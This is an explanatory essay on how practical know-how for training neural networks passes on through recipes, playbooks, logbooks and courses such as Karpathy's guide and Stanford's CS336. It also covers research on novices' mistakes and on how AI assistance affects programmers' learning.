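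Advice can also pass from teacher to student for decades. Phillip Isola, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a class in 2024 that the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik once advised his student Alyosha Efros to "become friends with every pixel", meaning that he should look at individual images and not just at summary scores. Efros passed this on to Isola. Karpathy recommends spending hours looking through thousands of examples before writing any code for the network, and says he has found duplicates and corrupted images that way. This advice is easy to give, but students need practice to notice when something looks wrong.

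### Recipes that companies keep private

In 2020, OpenAI published the learning rate and batch size of every GPT-3 model. When it released GPT-4 three years later, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. According to *Language Modeling from Scratch Overview and Tokenization* (2025), notes on a Stanford course, competitive pressure still limits what companies document.

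As a result, outsiders probably keep copying old recipes. They know which β₂ OpenAI used in 2020, but not whether its engineers still use it. Newer knowledge spreads mainly when employees leave a company, much as knowledge of how to build a laser moved with the people who had built one. Outsiders can repeat the experiments, but usually only on small models, and the results may not hold for large ones.

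Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still describe many of their methods, and the Allen Institute for AI has released the data and code for its Olmo models. If Collins was right, even publishing everything would not transfer all the know-how. Outsiders could learn the rest through conversation, but secrecy prevents that too.

Some open projects try to record the work as it happens. Marin, which trains language models in public, creates a web page for each experiment with its hypothesis or goal, and stores the code for all of them. Researchers can therefore see what the project tried and dropped, which papers usually leave out.

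### Karpathy's recipe

Karpathy wrote his recipe because many people knew how a convolutional layer works but had found it hard to get excellent results from a network. In his view, the main difficulty is that training "fails silently". A mistake in ordinary software often produces an error message, but a network with a mistake usually still trains and performs a bit worse. If a programmer flips images from left to right but forgets to flip their labels, the network may learn to detect the flipped images and reverse its answers for them.

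His remedy is to start with something very simple, add one complication at a time, and predict what each will do before running it. One check is to compare the initial loss with the value it should have. An untrained network that sorts images into n categories should give each a probability of about 1/n, so its loss should be about −ln(1/n), or 2.3 for ten categories. A much higher value means the network starts out giving wrong answers high probabilities, probably because of badly chosen initial weights. Another check is to train on as few as two examples. If the loss does not reach its lowest possible value, there is a bug.

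Karpathy also gives a reason to distrust inherited learning-rate schedules. Programs often measure training in epochs, or passes through the dataset, and a common schedule for ImageNet cuts the rate to a tenth after 30 epochs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, so with 256 images per batch the cut comes after 150,000 steps. If an engineer reuses the program on a dataset of 12,800 images, the cut comes after only 1,500 steps, when the network may have barely begun to learn.

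Other parts of the recipe are closer to folklore. Karpathy jokes that the best way to search for good hyperparameters is "to use an intern". For architecture, he advises finding the most closely related paper and copying its simplest design that works well. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it gives a beginner no way to judge the design.

The recipe spread quickly among people who train networks. Choe (2021), in *A recipe for training neural networks*, recommended it on a university laboratory's website, mostly for beginners. *Tips & Tricks for Training Neural Networks* tells readers to do everything Karpathy says. *Training Deep Learning Models* (2022) says the recipe nearly moved its writer to tears because it contained lessons he or she had learned the hard way. When people reach the same conclusions independently, that is weak evidence that the advice is good, because those who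 tried the recipe and gained nothing are less likely to write about it.

### Playbooks and a logbook

In January 2023 five researchers, most of them at Google, published a longer guide, *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023). Its preface describes an "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in getting networks to work well. The group blamed researchers who leave out the process to tell a cleaner story, engineers who have no time to generalize from their work, and textbook writers who avoid practical advice. Their guide therefore concentrates on the process of choosing hyperparameters.

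Their most useful idea is a way to design a fair experiment. In Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, they sort hyperparameters into three types:

- **Scientific:** the setting whose effect the experimenter wants to measure
- **Nuisance:** a setting that has to be tuned separately for each value of the scientific one
- **Fixed:** a setting that stays the same throughout, which limits how far the conclusion applies

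Suppose a team wants to know whether six layers are better than three. The number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because a rate that suits three layers may be too high for six, and using it for both could make the deeper network look worse than it is. If the team uses AdamW throughout, the answer may not apply to Muon. A team that followed this method would avoid the badly tuned baselines behind many claims of faster optimizers.

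The playbook is therefore more than a list of instructions, though in the version on Google's developer site its writers describe it as their opinions, "not any sort of objective truth". They meant to keep it up to date, but the public copy has hardly changed since about 2024. The university lecture *A Playbook for Tuning Deep Learning Models* uses it to teach a more scientific way of comparing optimizers.

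Meta took a different approach in 2022, when it released a logbook of more than 100 pages along with OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. The engineers trained it on 992 GPUs for about two months and restarted the run by hand at least 35 times. When the loss shot up, they often went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tried another optimizer partway through but dropped it when progress stalled.

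The logbook includes failures that papers usually leave out, and it is the most honest record of the four. But the engineers could not afford to repeat the run with only one thing changed, so the logbook's dates and graphs show which repairs preceded a recovery but not which ones caused it. Someone who copies those repairs would still be relying on folklore.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, published in October 2025, contains far more experiments. The team had trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. They tested each change on smaller models first and adopted it only if it helped, or saved computation without doing harm. Experiments and debugging took more than half as much GPU time as the main run.

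They still had to restart after about a trillion tokens, because the model was doing worse than expected. They ruled out other causes and traced the fault to the way the program divided each layer among several GPUs. The GPUs had all used the same random seed, so parts of the layer that should have started with different weights started with identical ones. Readers can follow this reasoning and use it on other faults. The playbook's ablations are less general, since they show which option did better in a small model but rarely why, and a different option could do better in a larger one.

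### Opinion and anecdote at MIT

Isola began his 2024 lecture on practical training by warning that it would be opinionated and draw on anecdotes from his own experience. He named his sources, which included Karpathy's posts, members of his lab, and a talk by Evan Shelhamer, a developer of Caffe, an older deep learning library. Students could therefore judge how much weight to give the advice, which they cannot do with a library default.

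For a new problem, Isola's standard recipe that year was to express the answer as a choice among categories and train a transformer with Adam. For practical work, he advised starting from a pretrained model. He suggested going down the list of best-scoring models until reaching one with 10,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users give stars to projects they like. Popular models are easier to use and get help with, but the rule also makes them more popular. Isola said the rule did not apply to research that tries to go beyond existing methods.

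Isola gave reasons for some of his other advice. He told students to avoid batch normalization because it ties a network's behaviour to the batch size, so changing the batch size means retuning the model. His own mistake with Pix2Pix, a program that turns one kind of image into another, illustrated the risk. The first public code applied batch normalization to a single example in one of its baselines. This removed the information the baseline needed, so Pix2Pix beat it easily. Pix2Pix still won after he corrected the bug.

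Some of the tips conflict. Isola told students to make training data harder so that the network would learn more. For example, OpenAI randomized the lighting, gravity and other conditions in a simulation used to train a robot hand. Training took roughly ten times as long to reach the same score, but the hand worked better in the real world. Isola then advised giving a network as much information as possible, which makes prediction easier. He acknowledged the conflict and thought the second tip was better, provided that people prevent the network from relying on misleading clues. A beginner would still need judgement to tell which extra information is misleading.

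He also recalled leaving a simple network to train while he and a colleague visited France. Two weeks later it was better than all their elaborate designs. Karpathy tells a similar story about a model he accidentally left training over a winter break, which was the best in its field when he returned. Both stories fit the earlier example of slow progress in the shallow directions of a bowl. But people who left a network running and found no improvement would have little reason to mention it.

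### Starting at the top or building everything

fast.ai, an organization founded by Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas, offers a free course for programmers that works from the top down. Students fine-tune a pretrained image classifier in the first lesson, with a few lines of code, and learn how it works later. Isola described such courses as focused on making systems run, with the mathematics perhaps secondary. That is fair for the early lessons, but a later fast.ai course has students rebuild much of the software from basic operations.

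Deep learning is taught in much the same order as optics in Rahimi's example, but it has fewer explanations to offer at the lower levels. Optical engineers start with rules and then learn a theory that explains them. A fast.ai student who goes down a level finds more detailed code, which shows exactly what an optimizer does but not why it works better than another.

Stanford's CS336, *Language Modeling from Scratch*, starts with the lowest-level components of a language model. Percy Liang, who teaches it with Tatsunori Hashimoto, explained why in a post quoted in *stanford cs336 spring 2025*: "Researchers are becoming detached from the technical details of how LMs work." In the first lecture, Liang said that researchers used to train their own models, later downloaded and fine-tuned pretrained ones, and now often just write prompts for a company's model. Each change saved work but hid more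 of the system from its user.

Stanford lists five assignments for the 2026 course:

1. **Basics:** build a tokenizer, a transformer and an optimizer, and train a small language model.
2. **Systems:** write a faster version of attention, and spread training over several GPUs.
3. **Scaling:** run small experiments through a training service and fit a scaling law.
4. **Data:** turn raw web pages into training text by filtering them and removing duplicates.
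5. **Alignment and reasoning:** use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve a model at mathematics.

In the 2025 version of the first assignment, students could not even use PyTorch's ready-made linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. They also removed or replaced parts of the finished model, such as its normalization layers, and measured the effect. These experiments are close to what Rahimi wanted because they let students study one part at a time.

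In the last assignment of that year, students used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B on the MATH problems. A larger version of the model improved when trained with random rewards, and Qwen's training data probably included the answers to the problems. A higher score was therefore poor evidence that a student's reward worked as intended.

#### What it takes to follow the course

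Stanford's CS336 is too advanced for beginners. Students need to be proficient in Python and familiar with PyTorch, and should know how computers store and move data. They also need calculus, linear algebra, probability and an earlier course in machine learning. They write at least ten times as much code as in other classes, and Stanford discourages them from using AI autocomplete. Students must apply for a place because the course needs so much computing power.

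A sponsor pays for enrolled students' computing, but anyone following the course at home has to rent it. In June 2025, Stanford (2025) listed prices of $1.99 to $3.29 an hour for one H100 GPU. In March 2026, the listed prices were $4.99 to $7.49 for a newer B200, or $3.05 if the provider may interrupt the work. A B200 is much faster, so the higher price doesn't mean the course has become more expensive. One engineer who worked through the 2025 version on their own spent about $350 on GPUs, roughly half of it on extra experiments, and worked about 16 hours a week for 12 weeks. For someone with a full-time job, the hours may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

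#### What the course cannot teach

*CS336 Lecture 1* divides knowledge of language models into three kinds. Mechanics is how the parts work, and mindset is the habit of making the best use of the available computation. According to the lecture, both carry over from small models to large ones. The third kind, intuition about which choices will produce a good model, is only partly teachable, because a choice that helps a small model may not help a large one.

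Some choices have no known justification. Noam Shazeer introduced SwiGLU, a component of most current language models, in 2020 and attributed the success of this and similar designs to "divine benevolence". Students can build SwiGLU from scratch and confirm that it helps without learning why.

For choices like this, the course relies on what other people have done. In *Everything you didn't want to know about LM architecture and training*, Hashimoto tells students that hands-on experience is the best way to learn and other people's experience the second best, and then compares the designs of many large models. A choice that most teams have made is probably reasonable, but teams also copy one another, so 20 models with the same setting are not 20 independent tests of it. Courses borrow from each other too. Durrett's 2026 course, *Building LLM Reasoners*, reuses slides and a figure from CS336.

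### Advice for people who want to explain training

Simon and colleagues give different advice to beginners who want to develop a theory of deep learning. They recommend running experiments often, because these are cheaper and quicker than experiments in most sciences, and keeping them as simple and revealing as possible. An experiment can check an assumption, show where a theory fails, or turn up something new to explain.

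Simon and colleagues also tell beginners to value understanding over record scores. Researchers often feel pressure to add a small practical gain to a scientific paper, but they think this usually weakens the science without changing what engineers do. They prefer ideas that others can use over difficult theorems, and suggest that beginners try several problems before settling on one.

The researchers acknowledge that their advice is not meant to bring the most citations in the short term, and that conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity over simplicity. A student who needs publications to get a job may not be able to follow it. The researchers based the advice on their own experience and did not compare students who followed it with students who didn't.

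Simon and colleagues say newcomers need little formal background, chiefly undergraduate mathematics and some familiarity with deep learning. But they warn against working alone, because reading and talking to AI systems cannot replace a human mentor. They also advise watching the talk about a paper as well as reading it, since a live presentation conveys much more of the nuance. Collins's laser builders had found the same limits in written instructions. Theorists also have unwritten know-how, and Simon and colleagues wrote their paper partly to set down intuitions that had circulated among them for years.

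## What is known about the effect on newcomers?

A fast-growing field has fewer experienced people for each newcomer, so mentors are harder to find. Rahimi had little evidence for his complaint about how newcomers were taught. Researchers have since studied students' mistakes and the effects of AI assistants, but hardly anyone has studied the effect of missing explanations.

### How many people are joining?

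NeurIPS had 1,354 registrants in 2010, 8,008 in 2017, when Rahimi gave his talk, and about 26,382 in 2025. Even if everyone from 2017 had come back in 2025, more than two thirds of the 2025 registrants would not have been at the talk. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

These figures don't measure how many people are new to the field, since a first-time attendee may be an experienced statistician. Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025) say in *Navigating Pitfalls* that most machine learning practitioners are early in their careers and lack deep practical experience. That is likely in such a young field, though they give no count.

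Computer science enrollment in the United States is falling. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), it fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programs, compared with fall 2025. Across all subjects, total enrollment hardly changed, doctoral enrollment fell by only 0.5%, and master's enrollment fell by 3.7%. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports an earlier survey, in which the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health combined fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025.

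The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links this drop in enrollment to costs, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about the effect of AI on technology fields. The drop should not be blamed on folklore. Most computer science students never do machine learning research, and those who do usually need several years to reach a conference like NeurIPS, so attendance could keep growing for some time after enrollment starts to fall.

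### What would harm look like?

Newcomers who learn only recipes might be unable to work out why a model performs badly. They might copy designs they cannot judge, or become discouraged and leave the field. No study seems to have compared newcomers given tested explanations with newcomers given only recipes, or to have followed beginners and recorded why some of them leave. The closest evidence concerns how people choose settings and what students get wrong.

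#### Choosing hyperparameters

*Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 people who build models and a survey of 71 about how they search for good settings. Some tune by hand, and others use an automatic method. With nine training runs to tune the learning rate and the weight decay, grid search tries every combination of three values of each. Random search draws new values for every run, so it tries nine of each, which is better if only one of the two settings matters much. Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to predict which values to try next, and tends to need the fewest runs.

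Most people in the survey had tuned by hand, and some interviewees had social reasons for their choice of method. Two academics used grid search because their research communities already knew it, and they would have had to explain Bayesian optimization in their papers. Others used whatever was customary in their laboratory. One thought Bayesian optimization would suit the work better but tuned by hand because their community preferred to adjust pretrained models manually. This is close to what Rahimi described.

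Many people tuned their models by hand because they wanted to understand them. They guessed what a setting would do, changed it, and saw at once whether they were right. In the survey, 69% said better understanding was one of their goals, and they rated manual tuning as very helpful for it. Several interviewees also avoided search methods they did not understand.

Hasebrook and colleagues did not set out to study beginners. Their interviewees had about five years' experience on average, and only four had less than two. They asked how people searched for settings but not where the first values came from, so we can't infer from their study how often people simply copy a learning rate.

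#### Students' mistakes

*Identifying Common Errors in Open-Ended Machine Learning Projects* (Skripchuk, Shi and Price, 2022) examined more than 2,500 blocks of code by 63 students in an advanced undergraduate course. Hyperparameter tuning, the use of software libraries and the misuse of test data were among the most common sources of error.

*Common Errors in Machine Learning Projects* (Zimmermann, Allin and Zhang, 2023) found similar problems in 30 project reports from another course. Students had to justify their choices in these reports, so the reports also showed faulty reasoning. Some students used a bag of words, which represents a text by its word counts, only with a simple classifier called Naive Bayes, although other classifiers can use the same counts. These students seem to have learned that the two go together without learning what each one does. Such mistakes were associated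 with lower accuracy on new data, though weaker students may also have had lower accuracy for other reasons.

Beginners also misdiagnose failures. In *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli, 2022), two lecturers describe students who misunderstand overfitting, where a model fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. People commonly mistake errors in their code for overfitting. The lecturers drew on their own teaching and did not measure how often this happens.

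These studies only weakly support Rahimi, because good explanations exist for most of the mistakes. Any textbook explains why test data must stay separate from training data. The students had either not learned the explanation or failed to apply it, so they needed better teaching or more practice rather than new theory. Experienced researchers make some of the same mistakes, such as the leakage found in published papers. Beginners are also not alone in relying on known parts, since none of the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment invented a new one.

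Students may not notice that an explanation is missing. Farhana, Wu and colleagues surveyed 83 students at five American universities between 2020 and 2022 for *Challenges and Preferences of Learning Machine Learning*. When asked about difficulties in applying machine learning, students gave 31 answers about choosing a suitable technique and only seven about feature selection or parameter tuning. A student who accepts a library's default settings has no reason to report tuning as a difficulty. When asked how they wanted to learn, 59 students mentioned hands-on projects and 17 mentioned lectures on theory. Sixty of the 83 students attended the same university, so the results may reflect how it teaches.

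#### Debugging with ChatGPT

Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, watched eight student novices look for faults in a machine learning program with ChatGPT's help. The program used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict whether a person had a high income. The researchers had chosen three problems:

- The trees could grow without limit, so the model overfitted.
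- The program didn't shuffle the data before dividing it into training and test sets.
- One income group was much rarer than the other, and the model did badly on it.

Two participants dealt with all three problems, four dealt with two of them, and two dealt with only one. The original program scored 0.16 on a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and the best possible score was about 0.32. The participants' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one was worse than the original.

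Scores on a short knowledge test before the task correlated very strongly with the final results (r = 0.93), while participants' ratings of their own experience did not. Those who knew more tended to ask ChatGPT about specific ideas of their own. Others asked what was wrong with the code and followed ChatGPT's suggestions. One participant asked for code to standardize the features, which a random forest doesn't need, and ChatGPT provided it with no caveat. All eight participants thought they had learned something, but in interviews they mostly mentioned details such as the names of settings, and their confidence in their debugging skills did not improve.

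The experiment had only eight participants, so the correlation could easily be much weaker in a larger group. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether it helped or hindered them. The participants also used a small model, GPT-4o mini, and today's assistants would probably find all three faults. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that four earlier language models each caught fewer than half of a set of common machine learning mistakes, though newer models probably catch more.

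### A randomized trial of AI assistance

The best experiment on how relying on ready-made answers affects learning comes from ordinary programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half were randomly assigned to work with an AI assistant, GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete, correct solutions. Everyone could use web search and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

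The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 50% compared with 65% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), about three quarters of a standard deviation, and largest for questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

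Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
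| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did much better than those who only wanted working code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or knowledgeable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny. Most of the people who asked for explanations only matched the average of the group without AI, so the table does not show that explanations from an assistant are better than working alone.

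Dealing with errors probably helped the group without AI. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the group's errors involved ideas specific to Trio. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so effort alone did not seem to help.

#### Does this apply to machine learning?

Someone who hands a task to an AI assistant, like someone who copies a recipe, gets a working result without having to understand it. The trial therefore makes it more plausible that newcomers who copy recipes learn less. However, it compared people with and without AI, not people with and without an explanation, and it differs from machine learning research in important ways.

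The assistant could answer conceptual questions about Trio correctly because Trio's documentation explains how it works. A newcomer who asks why a model needs 2,000 steps of warmup may get only a fluent version of the folklore. The programmers could also learn from Trio's error messages, whereas a badly trained network often produces none, as Karpathy warned. Working without AI may therefore teach a beginner less about training networks than it taught these programmers about Trio.

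The trial also lasted only about an hour, and research skills take years to develop. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' programming experience, and they had little reason to remember Trio afterwards. One critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that the result concerns learning something new, not the effect of AI on programmers in general. This objection matters less here because newcomers to machine learning are mostly learning new things.

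Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do whole tasks to have a larger effect than a chat assistant, because they require less of their users. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Other studies found little or no harm. In *ChatGPT*, Anderson (2026) observed ten advanced students extending a large program, five of them with AI, and saw the same kinds of problem-solving in both groups. In a study cited by *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a code generator did not harm the learning of 69 children and teenagers. Ten students are too few to rule out an effect, and school pupils may have had more guidance than an engineer at work.

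In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the professionals who responded named loss of skills as a challenge. But 19 of the 20 people interviewed for the same study said they built up their own understanding before giving AI unfamiliar work. One interviewee had built a project with unfamiliar tools and could check what the project did, but not its code.

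Stanford's AI policy for CS336 would allow some of the uses that were associated with high scores in the trial. Students may ask a language model about concepts or low-level programming, but may not have it solve an assignment. The teachers also strongly encourage students to turn off AI autocomplete, which in their experience "makes it much harder to engage deeply with the content", though they cite no measurement of this.

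### Who can afford to practise?

If LeCun's skill came from running more experiments than almost anyone else, as Rahimi supposed, newcomers need computing power to develop the same intuition. The sponsor of CS336 gives people $30 of free computing a month, which buys less than five hours on a B200 GPU at its March 2026 price. Semenov and colleagues' optimizer benchmark took 30,000 GPU hours, which would cost $60,000 at $2 an hour.

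A shortage of computing power also changes how people work. Three scientists told Hasebrook and colleagues that they tuned settings by hand to use fewer runs, because they could predict what a setting would do. Another tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared machines. Beginners can't yet predict what a setting will do, and they have the most to gain from extra runs.

In the survey by Farhana and colleagues, 3 of the 54 students with up to a year's experience mentioned hardware as a difficulty, compared with 9 of the 29 with more experience. The numbers are small, but they suggest that hardware becomes a problem after the first course, when students try larger datasets or models. The survey did not measure whether students with less computing power learned less.

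Newcomers can still do useful experiments cheaply. A student could afford to repeat Santurkar and colleagues' tests of batch normalization today. Testing whether such a result holds for a large language model is much harder.

### Who reviews the papers?

The growth in submissions also affects who judges newcomers' work. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, slightly more than one for each paper submitted. If each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer writes about four. If the number of reviewers has grown as fast as the number of papers, more than half of the 2025 reviewers did not review for the conference in 2020. The organizers also had to recruit more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions.

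Experienced reviewers are hard to recruit. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review proposals, most of them from its lists of the best reviewers in earlier years, and only 353 agreed. The organizers of the main program, who need reviewers for papers, depend on many of the same people.

An inexperienced reviewer may find it easier to check whether a paper has the highest score than whether its explanation is sound. Newcomers would then learn to chase scores and later apply the same standard as reviewers. This is plausible, but there seems to be no direct evidence that inexperienced reviewers favour high scores or complicated methods more than experienced ones do. In 2017, when the field was much smaller, Huszár complained about the emphasis on scores, so inexperience is unlikely to be the only cause.

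NeurIPS has begun to do more teaching itself. For a full-day primer in Sydney on December 7, NeurIPS (2026) asked for presenters who could clearly explain a recent technical idea, whether or not they had invented it. Presenters also had to supply original teaching materials, which will be free for anyone to use. This is a small step towards the better teaching that Rahimi wanted.

### Can newcomers contribute sooner?

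Ready-made models and AI assistants may also help newcomers more than they harm them. In studies reviewed by Shen and Tamkin, an assistant helped call centre workers resolve 15% more issues on average, and programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.5% faster. Less experienced people gained the most in both cases. But AI advice to small business owners in Kenya improved results for those who were already doing well and worsened results for the others.

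People can produce more with AI without learning more. In one of the studies, people wrote better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they later worked alone. In another, consultants could do technical work with AI that they could not do without it. A newcomer may not mind relying on the assistant if it is always available, but will still need to recognize when its advice is wrong.

Outsiders have contributed to machine learning with pretrained models. Meta's first LLaMA models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. In June 2023, a developer known online as kaiokendev described a way to extend such a model to about 8,000 tokens by dividing each token's position number by four. The token at position 8,000, for example, gets the number 2,000, which is within the range used in training. Researchers at Meta had developed the same method independently, and they acknowledged the developer's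 blog post in their paper.

EleutherAI, which built the Pythia models, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Its founders worked outside the large laboratories, though some were not beginners. These two cases show that outsiders can make useful advances, but not how many others tried and failed. Kaiokendev's contribution required a pretrained model.
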